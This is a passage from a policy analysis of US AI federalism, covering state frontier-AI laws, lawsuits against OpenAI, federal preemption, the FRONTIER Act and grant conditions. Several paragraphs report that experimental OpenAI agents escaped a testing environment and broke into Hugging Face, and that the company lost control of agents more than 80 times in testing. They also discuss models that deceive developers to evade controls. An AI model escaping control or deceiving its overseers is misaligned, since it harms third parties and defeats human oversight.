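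A simple calculation with invented figures shows what dividing a system changes. Suppose a national system has a 10 percent chance each year of serious misuse that exposes everyone's records. The alternative is fifty city systems of equal size, each of which can expose only its own residents' records.

| Arrangement | Average share of people exposed each year | Chance that everyone is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
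| One national system, 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Fifty separate systems, 10% risk each | 10% | Almost zero |
| Fifty separate systems with weaker oversight, 20% risk each | 20% | Almost zero |
| The same fifty, plus a 5% risk that a shared vendor exposes them all | 24% | 5% |

Splitting the surveillance system among states and cities replaces a small chance of national misuse with frequent local misuse, without reducing average exposure. This is better if the main fear is a national ruler who wants to find every opponent at once, but worse for a resident whose own police force is the most likely abuser. Weak local oversight makes splitting the system less worthwhile, and using a shared vendor removes some of the protection against national misuse.

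Many police forces share vendors. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) reports that experts worry more about the software behind real-time crime centres than about individual cameras, because the software combines immense amounts of data from different sources. Once two cities keep their records in the same product, connecting them may take only a change of settings and an agreement. According to a lawsuit filed in 2026, Westchester County, north of New York City, has already shared a database of 1.6 billion plate scans with more than 50 outside agencies, including ICE.

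Competition between governments does not reliably slow this process. Cities can compete to protect privacy, but also to look modern and attract companies, and if one government declines to fund a system, another may pay for it. Missouri declined to help fund face recognition on Kansas City buses because of concerns about the technology. The city went ahead with local and federal money, according to WTOP News' *A city’s push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (2026).

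Incompatible records once gave people some protection that the law did not, because combining them took months of clerical work. AI that can read scanned reports and match names across formats removes much of that work. Separate local systems will then protect people from a central government only if someone outside the police can see each connection and has the legal power to refuse it.

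## State AI laws as a counterweight

State legislatures can also regulate the private companies that build or use AI, as well as the state's own agencies and cities. These laws cannot control how a federal agency uses AI, because intergovernmental immunity, the doctrine behind the defeat of Virginia's mask law, bars states from regulating the federal government. A state can affect federal AI only indirectly, by imposing duties on the companies that supply it or by limiting the data its own police collect and could later share with federal agencies.

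### Three laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses its own safeguards but is legally required to follow them. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety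 and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat most of this wording.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
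| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

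If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

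SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because no injuries were reported, SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents' behaviour met that exception.

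A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If developers each year needed only a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year would take about 0.7 × 10^26 next year, and the laws would no longer cover it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

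### What the states learn and what they can enforce

These laws give state governments a source of information that does not pass through the federal government. New York's new office can write its own rules and charges large developers to cover its costs, so a president cannot close it or cut its budget. In California and Illinois, employees who manage safety risks can report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. The attorneys general decide whether to sue for the main penalties.

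Part of this independence depends on whether the states later accept federal standards. All three laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has accepted. New York would still receive a copy of each report. SB 53 does not require copies, so California could stop receiving reports if it accepted a federal standard. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

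The public will learn much less than regulators will. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will instead publish anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. Illinois's audit partly addresses this problem by giving the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

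The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating in the state unless they file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, but the civil penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

State AI laws face a free-speech lawsuit as well as federal attempts to displace them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also undermine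 the public reporting requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Requirements to report confidentially to a regulator would probably be easier to defend than requirements to make public statements.

### Suing under older laws

State attorneys general do not need a special AI law to act. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. In October, eight more states sued in their own courts under consumer protection law: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others while OpenAI presented it as safe.

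The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Such an order would let a state judge restrict research that no federal statute restricts. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, like the president, but they still acted where the federal government had not. However, suing a company is politically easier than resisting the president.

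California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, the doctrine against conduct that endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office had subpoenaed the company in October. A state with investigators and subpoena power can therefore learn about incidents that fall outside SB 53's narrow definition.

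Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

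### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, not just the largest developers. It required these companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to complete impact assessments, which the attorney general could demand to see.

The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before its main duties took effect. The replacement dropped the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It relies instead on telling people when software has influenced a decision, and on letting them correct errors and ask for human review. These rules may still help people affected by a bad decision, but the state lost a way to find problems before anyone complains.

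### Limits on the state's own agencies

State laws on government use of AI mostly protect residents from their own state and local officials. A Washington State law passed in 2020 makes an agency publish a report and hold public meetings before it uses face recognition, and a person must review decisions with legal effects. Police generally need a warrant to identify people in real time or track them persistently, with exceptions for emergencies and for court orders to find missing people or identify the dead. The safeguards do not cover some of the joint work where federal power is greatest, because the law does not apply when a federal rule requires an agency to use a particular system, or when the agency works with a federal partner to carry out a mandate from Congress.

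Maine went further in 2021 and barred most government use of face recognition. Police investigating a serious crime may ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run a search. Local police therefore do not build their own systems, but the state still relies on a federal one.

Texas has a weaker rule on biometric collection. Since January 2026, it has barred state and local agencies from using AI to identify people from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without their consent. But the ban applies only if the collection would violate a right the person already has under other law.

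Automated benefit decisions show why a state might limit its own use of AI. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, often with no human review. In 2023, Connecticut passed a broader law on state agencies' use of AI. It requires a public inventory that records whether each system makes decisions independently or only informs them. Agencies must also assess new systems for unlawful discrimination before using them. The law covers benefits agencies but not city police departments, and an assessment does not guarantee that a person will review each denial of benefits.

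State AI laws limit central power when they stop a state or city from building systems that a federal agency could use. For example, federal agents cannot use a city's live face-recognition network if the city never built one. A rule that only requires human review leaves the cameras and records in place, and a federal agency that obtains a copy of the records can ignore the rule.

### The argument for AI federalism

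Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* makes the fullest legal case for letting states regulate AI. He argues that Americans disagree about what AI policy should achieve, and that a single national policy would settle the disagreement in favour of whoever controlled Washington, while state laws keep other approaches in force. States can, for example, write a former president's AI policy into their own law after a new president revokes it.

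Rubenstein also argues that states can try several rules at once and correct them sooner than Congress could. Illinois, for example, added audits to an approach that California had already adopted. But incident reports are confidential, which will make it hard for outsiders to tell which version works best.

He also sees value in the friction that state legislation creates. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Because the bill had a serious chance of becoming law, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google openly opposed binding rules, although they had told Congress they supported government oversight. Conflicting state laws can also give companies a reason to accept a compromise in Congress that they would otherwise block.

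### Patchworks, lobbying and California's influence

Companies complain about having to meet different requirements in different states. Rubenstein accepts that the compliance costs are real and can fall hardest on small companies. One of his sources describes an insurer that abandoned an AI tool because three states had conflicting rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state frontier AI laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging one, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model. The second description fits better because a company that reports incidents within 72 hours, protects whistleblowers and hires an auditor will satisfy the strictest version of each of those duties, and companies below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of them. The complaint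 about a patchwork had more force against Colorado's original act, which applied to many ordinary businesses.

However, the more alike the state laws are, the more one state decides for everyone. Texans who use a model built to California's requirements had no vote in California. Rubenstein acknowledges that the strictest state may set the national standard, which would leave states less room to experiment separately. States may also copy the gaps in each other's laws. All three frontier laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating the same risks.

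Companies can lobby state legislatures as well as Congress. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York dropped audits and whistleblower protection from its bill and reduced the fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the exclusion for federal activity among the changes that narrowed SB 53. These changes alone do not prove that lobbyists were responsible. Rubenstein argues that the industry helped create the patchwork of state laws it complains about, because blocking federal rules gave states a reason to write their own.

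Many states also lack the staff to check what developers tell them. Even California, home to several leading labs, announced only in late 2025 that its attorney general would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Illinois's private auditors may supply some of this expertise, though the state will then depend on their judgment.

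### When a developer supplies a federal agency

Suppose a large California developer trains a new frontier model and sells it to ICE, which uses it to search video, link records and choose people to investigate. Assume all three state laws are fully in force and the developer also operates in New York and Illinois.

The developer would still have to publish a report on the model, because the laws count making a model available to any "third party" as deployment, with no exception for government customers. The report must state the model's intended uses, so it could reveal the surveillance work. But the developer may remove details to protect national security or public safety, and must explain what it removed only as far as those concerns allow. If ICE instead bought a model already on the market, without substantial changes, the sale would not trigger a new report.

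SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. ICE could therefore override California's publication duty by insisting on a secrecy clause in its contract with a developer. The New York and Illinois laws contain no such exception, so developers would still have to comply with them unless federal law displaced them. The federal government could argue that these laws interfere with its operations. A claim of discrimination would be weak because the laws treat all large developers alike.

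The developer would still have to follow its safety framework, report a qualifying incident and, in Illinois, submit to an annual audit. None of these duties would limit whom ICE may watch. Thousands of mistaken arrests would not meet the laws' definition of catastrophic risk. An engineer who objected to unlawful surveillance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because SB 53 protects only reports about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 itself.

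State laws on frontier developers would not cover many surveillance suppliers, such as companies that train specialized face-matching systems or build software on someone else's model. Privacy law may cover them instead. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before collecting a person's face geometry. The ACLU sued Clearview AI under that law, after the company had built its face database from online photographs. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. The settlement still allowed it to sell to federal agencies, and ICE has continued to buy its service.

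## Overriding states by preemption and by money

Congress could preempt, or override, most state laws on frontier AI developers with a few lines in a statute. The anticommandeering rule bars it from taking control of a state's police officers, but it can offer the state money to lend them. Preemption and conditional funding (federal money offered on condition that a state does or stops doing something) are the main lawful ways to overcome a state's resistance. Both depend on Congress, but since 2025 the Trump administration has mostly tried to use them without it.

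### How federal law displaces state law

In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state rules it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) points out that states kept their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences.

Conflict preemption does not require an express preemption clause. A court applies it when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. If a federal statute required a developer to keep an incident report secret and a state law required the developer to publish it, the federal statute would override the state law. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that courts infer Congress left no room for state law. Courts have read the Atomic Energy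 Act this way for the construction and operation of nuclear plants, though many other state laws still apply to those plants.

A federal law can also set either a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. Suppose Congress gave AI developers five days to report a serious incident. As a floor, that deadline would replace only California's 15 days, while as a ceiling it would also replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as a law that sets a 24-hour deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident, because someone has to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

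Under *Murphy*, the sports-betting case, a preemptive law must regulate private actors and cannot give orders to state legislatures. A bare ban on state AI laws might look like such an order, but Congress could defend it as giving developers a right to operate free of those laws. Justice Alito's opinion in *Murphy* explained that the airline law is valid because it in effect gives airlines a similar right to set fares and routes free of state rules.

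### Why an executive order cannot do it

A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, because preemption requires an act of Congress, or at least authority that Congress has delegated. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that the Justice Department cannot avoid this limit by suing, since it must still show a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or other federal law.

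If no federal statute overrides a state law, federal lawyers can still challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has not acted. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed state law fails only if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult material partly because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York.

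That approach has since lost ground. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although the ban mostly affected farms in other states. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that companies can now adapt their services state by state. It cites a 2025 ruling that upheld a Texas age-verification law, but that was a free-speech case and helps the states only indirectly. The argument also applies better to chatbots than to the models behind them, because a company can switch off a feature in one state but will not train fifty versions of a frontier model. Even so, most duties in the state frontier laws involve publishing documents and reporting incidents, which cost little compared with training.

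### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all AI-specific laws for ten years. Supporters in the Senate shortened the period to five years, exempted laws that apply to all technologies, and tied the pause to new broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Bullock mainly objects that the moratorium would have replaced state rules with nothing. He compares the moratorium to dividing authority over electricity a few years after its invention, before anyone knew that long-distance transmission would create an interstate power market.

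President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. It also directed Commerce to deny some broadband money to states with laws on that list, and other agencies to consider similar terms for their grants.

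Governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said that an executive order "can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

The order directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The second exemption matters more for central power because it covers limits on police face recognition. But it applies only to the proposed bill, so the Task Force may still challenge these laws.

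The attorney general set up the Task Force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, but much of the plan then stalled. Commerce missed its March deadline for the list, which National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* still counted among the stalled items in May. The delay also held up the broadband penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline to consider a national disclosure standard, because both depend on the list.

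The order singled out one state law, Colorado's AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. The department based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than on preemption. It argued that Colorado violated that guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force, so the Task Force's part in the case is unclear.

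Colorado replaced the act on May 14, before any court ruled, so the federal government got much of what it wanted without winning the suit. The suit may not have caused the change, though, because Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act before Trump signed his order.

### Pressure without preemption

In a framework dated March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute that would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but keep general laws on fraud and child protection (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It also opposed creating a federal AI regulator, so no single federal body would take up the authority that states lost.

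In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. It would declare a law like Colorado's preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The proposal relies on the theory in Trump's order that a state law requiring a model to alter truthful answers forces the company to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. But a company that openly tells customers how it adjusts its model's answers deceives nobody, so it could obey both laws. An FTC policy statement also is not a binding rule, so it could not displace a state law by itself, as Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* explains.

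Informal pressure has worked better than these legal theories. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the June primary, with 69.5 percent of the vote, and could bring the bill back.

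In *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) call this "managed federalism", in which states keep their legal authority but hesitate to use it. They also describe an Arizona proposal on labelling deceptive AI media that lost momentum after the executive order. The Utah letter is stronger evidence, because Ko and Stroud were involved in the Arizona proposal and early proposals often fail for local reasons.

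### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have come closest to a bipartisan preemption law. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft that would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After objections, they split up the draft and in July introduced its safety provisions, with narrower preemption, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). On November 19 Trahan proposed changing that preemption to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

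| | June draft | July bill | November proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What states could not regulate | How companies develop AI | Developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | The same subjects, if the state law is weaker |
| Stricter state laws | Displaced | Displaced | Kept |
| Time limit | Three years, unless Congress renews it | None | Full text not released |

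At a debate on December 1, Fiefia attributed the three-year clause to the FRONTIER Act and attacked it, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The clause comes from the June draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would displace fewer state laws, but permanently.

The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, although a state could argue that "new" exempts existing laws. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and control their own agencies' use of AI, so a state ban on police face recognition would remain in force.

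The bill would displace the state laws but create federal rules that are stronger in some ways. The largest developers would have to hire verification organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developers' safeguards are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

State attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But under the verification rules, a federal suit over the same violations would pause a state's suit. A president who wanted to protect a favoured company could therefore delay the states by filing a weak federal case, though neglecting enforcement would not stop them from suing. Like the state laws, the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would not restrain federal surveillance.

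None of this had become law by early December 2026. The bill will expire with the current Congress and need reintroducing. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could veto the new version, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate on the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

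### One national rule or many

The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, and an attack using a stolen model could cross state lines in seconds. The federal government also has classified intelligence and export controls that no state can match. Even Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

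The technology industry's case rests more on cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict collecting or keeping the information needed to do it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Bullock replies that most such laws put no meaningful burden on developers.

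The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published a more ambitious legal argument for limiting the states, which its author calls the "obstruction doctrine". It would stop states from closing off national markets, regulating subjects that need a single national rule, or interfering with national projects already under way. The author bases it on older Supreme Court cases. In 1945, for example, the Court struck down Arizona's limits on train length because a railroad cannot sensibly rebuild its trains at each border.

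A frontier model resembles the long train in that a state that dictated how companies train it would be regulating everyone's model. But a requirement to file a safety report doesn't change the model. The doctrine could also leave a subject unregulated if the subject needs a national rule and Congress fails to write one. Its author acknowledges that no source endorses it as a formal doctrine and presents it as the start of a research project.

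Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, does not oppose national standards, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. State legislators also have a democratic argument that Congress should not stop them from legislating on a subject it has barely regulated. In June 2026, 203 of them wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year freeze. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats, 98 were Republicans and one was an independent.

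Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should happen until Congress acts and whether states may go further once it has. On both points, a floor limits central power more than a ceiling does, because it lets states keep their own source of information about developers.

The alliance of state legislators is also some evidence against the view that American states act as branches of the national parties. Republicans opposed a Republican president's policy in large numbers when it threatened their own authority, much as Madison predicted. In Utah, however, a letter to a party colleague was enough to make the state back down.

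### When an offer becomes compulsion

Congress can attach conditions to federal money to achieve what it could not command directly. Three main Supreme Court cases limit this power. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution argued that a federal grant law obliged the state to treat them in the least restrictive setting. The Court disagreed, comparing a grant to a contract and reasoning that a state cannot knowingly accept a condition unless Congress has stated it "unambiguously".

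In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The Court required such conditions to serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the program's purpose, and not make states violate the Constitution. It also said pressure might at some point become compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget, which the Court considered only "mild encouragement".

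The Court first found that a condition crossed that line in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act told states to extend Medicaid to more people or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Medicaid made up more than 20 percent of the average state's spending, and the federal government paid 50 to 83 percent of the cost, so refusing put more than 10 percent of the average state's budget at risk. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". Seven justices found the threat unconstitutional, so states could refuse the expansion and keep their old programs.

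The table compares those amounts with the broadband money that Trump's AI order threatened in West Virginia, one of the most exposed states.

| Threat | Share of the state's yearly budget | Equivalent in a state with a $50 billion budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highway money in *Dole* | Under 0.5% | Under $250 million |
| Broadband money in West Virginia (one-time) | 2.8% | $1.4 billion |
| Medicaid money in *NFIB* | Over 10% | Over $5 billion |

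The Court has never said what share of a state's budget, between 0.5 and 10 percent, a funding threat must reach to become compulsion. It also has not settled how to count a condition that the government attaches to many grants at once. Ten grants worth 1 percent of a budget each seem too small to compel a state when considered separately, but the threat of losing all ten would match the one in *NFIB*.

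### Broadband money and AI laws

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 to connect places without fast internet. In 2025 the administration cut the program's costs and freed an estimated $21 billion. Trump's AI order would deny BEAD money for uses other than building networks to states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration argues that AI increases demand for fast connections, so laws that hinder AI undermine the program.

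McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, expects the coercion argument to fail because the sums are far below those in *NFIB*. He works for a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, which makes this concession somewhat more credible. His main objection to the strategy is that the BEAD statute never mentions AI. The statute divides the money by a formula based on how many places lack service. It lets officials judge how a state will spend its share, but not what other laws the state has passed. Under the administration's reasoning, officials could also deny broadband money to states that restrict cryptocurrency.

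A state with the better argument might still struggle to get a court to consider it. Under the statute, challenges go to a single court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the agency's decisions unless they involve corruption or similar misconduct. McGrail thinks states could argue that these limits on review don't protect decisions the statute doesn't authorize, but he notes that the Supreme Court has recently allowed such claims only in narrow circumstances.

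### Sanctuary and disaster grants

Money matters even more in disputes over sanctuary policies, because Congress cannot order local officials to help enforce immigration law. In early 2025 Trump told agencies to withhold federal money from sanctuary jurisdictions. In April Judge William Orrick of San Francisco barred the administration from withholding it from the local governments that had sued, and in August he extended the order to more than thirty others, including Los Angeles and Chicago. He found that the president had probably usurped Congress's power over spending, and that much of the threatened money was unrelated to immigration.

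In June 2025 Judge John McConnell of Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from making road and transit money for 20 states conditional on their help with immigration enforcement. In September Judge William Smith, also of Rhode Island, struck down the same kind of condition on disaster and emergency grants from the Department of Homeland Security. He found it vague, coercive and unrelated to the purpose of many of the grants.

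These rulings leave open a condition that Congress writes into a police grant, states clearly and ties to a modest sum. The Second Circuit's 2020 decision upholding conditions on police grants supports this reading, although several other appeals courts rejected similar conditions.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has also used its grants to promote SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship. Its 2025 terms for homeland security grants, which help states prepare for terrorism and other emergencies, required states to use SAVE to confirm that poll workers were citizens. A poll worker's citizenship has little to do with preventing terrorism, so the condition looks vulnerable under *Dole*. A governor would still find it hard to refuse money for emergency crews over a check that takes a few minutes. Each agreement also makes a disputed federal database a more routine part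 of state government.

### Shared programs as weapons

Huq and Clopton (2026), in *Agonistic Federalism*, describe these disputes as part of a new "zero-sum, no-holds-barred" contest between the federal government and the states. The two sides are fighting over who gets to decide as well as over the policy. In one of their examples, the Agriculture Department cut off money for programs that feed poor children in Maine after the state let two transgender children compete in a sporting event. The federal government also demanded an apology from the governor.

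They identify three main federal tactics since 2025. The government punishes states through joint programs they depend on, withdraws national services such as weather forecasting that states cannot easily replace, and arrests or prosecutes local officials over policy disputes.

Washington can punish states through joint programs. Huq and Clopton show how these programs give Washington power over the states, which need its money, while Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue that the same programs give states power over Washington. Which side can hold out longer depends on the program. If a state stopped running food assistance, federal officials could not quickly replace its caseworkers, but the state's residents would go hungry first.

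AI may tilt this balance further toward Washington. Tools that already flag grants conflicting with the president's diversity orders could also match thousands of grants to a state's disputed policies.

The paper acknowledges that earlier scholars described "coercive" and "punitive" federalism, and that its model captures only one tendency in federal-state relations. The evidence for a lasting change comes from a single administration. The paper does not recommend the new style, and warns that retaliation by either side could provoke further retaliation.

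### Winning in court and waiting for money

Courts have removed many illegal grant conditions, but states still face the threat of losing the money. After Judge Smith's ruling, Homeland Security put its immigration conditions back into grant documents, stating that they would apply if a higher court reversed him, and he ordered the department to remove them. Within days of his original decision, FEMA also cut about $233 million in security grants to states with sanctuary policies. The states had to file a second lawsuit to keep money for which they had just won fair terms, and another Rhode Island judge, Mary McElroy, halted the cuts on September 30.

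Recovering money an agency has already cut off can take even longer. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that claims for payment under cancelled grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court that awards money after the fact. A state may therefore have to ask one court to strike down a policy and another to order payment.

The harm from a delay depends on how much cash the recipient has or can borrow. Suppose a state receives $100 million a year in equal monthly payments, and the federal government withholds them for nine months before losing in court. If the state can borrow at 4 percent to cover the gap, it pays a little over $1 million in interest. A small city or charity that depends on the same program may be unable to borrow. It would then lay off its staff in the second month and would not get them back when the money arrived in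 the tenth.

Delay therefore puts the least pressure on large states with good credit, which are also best able to sue. Cities and charities have more reason to accept a condition that a court would probably strike down. A state could protect them by lending them money until the courts rule, if it accepts the risk of losing in court.

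## European law above the national government

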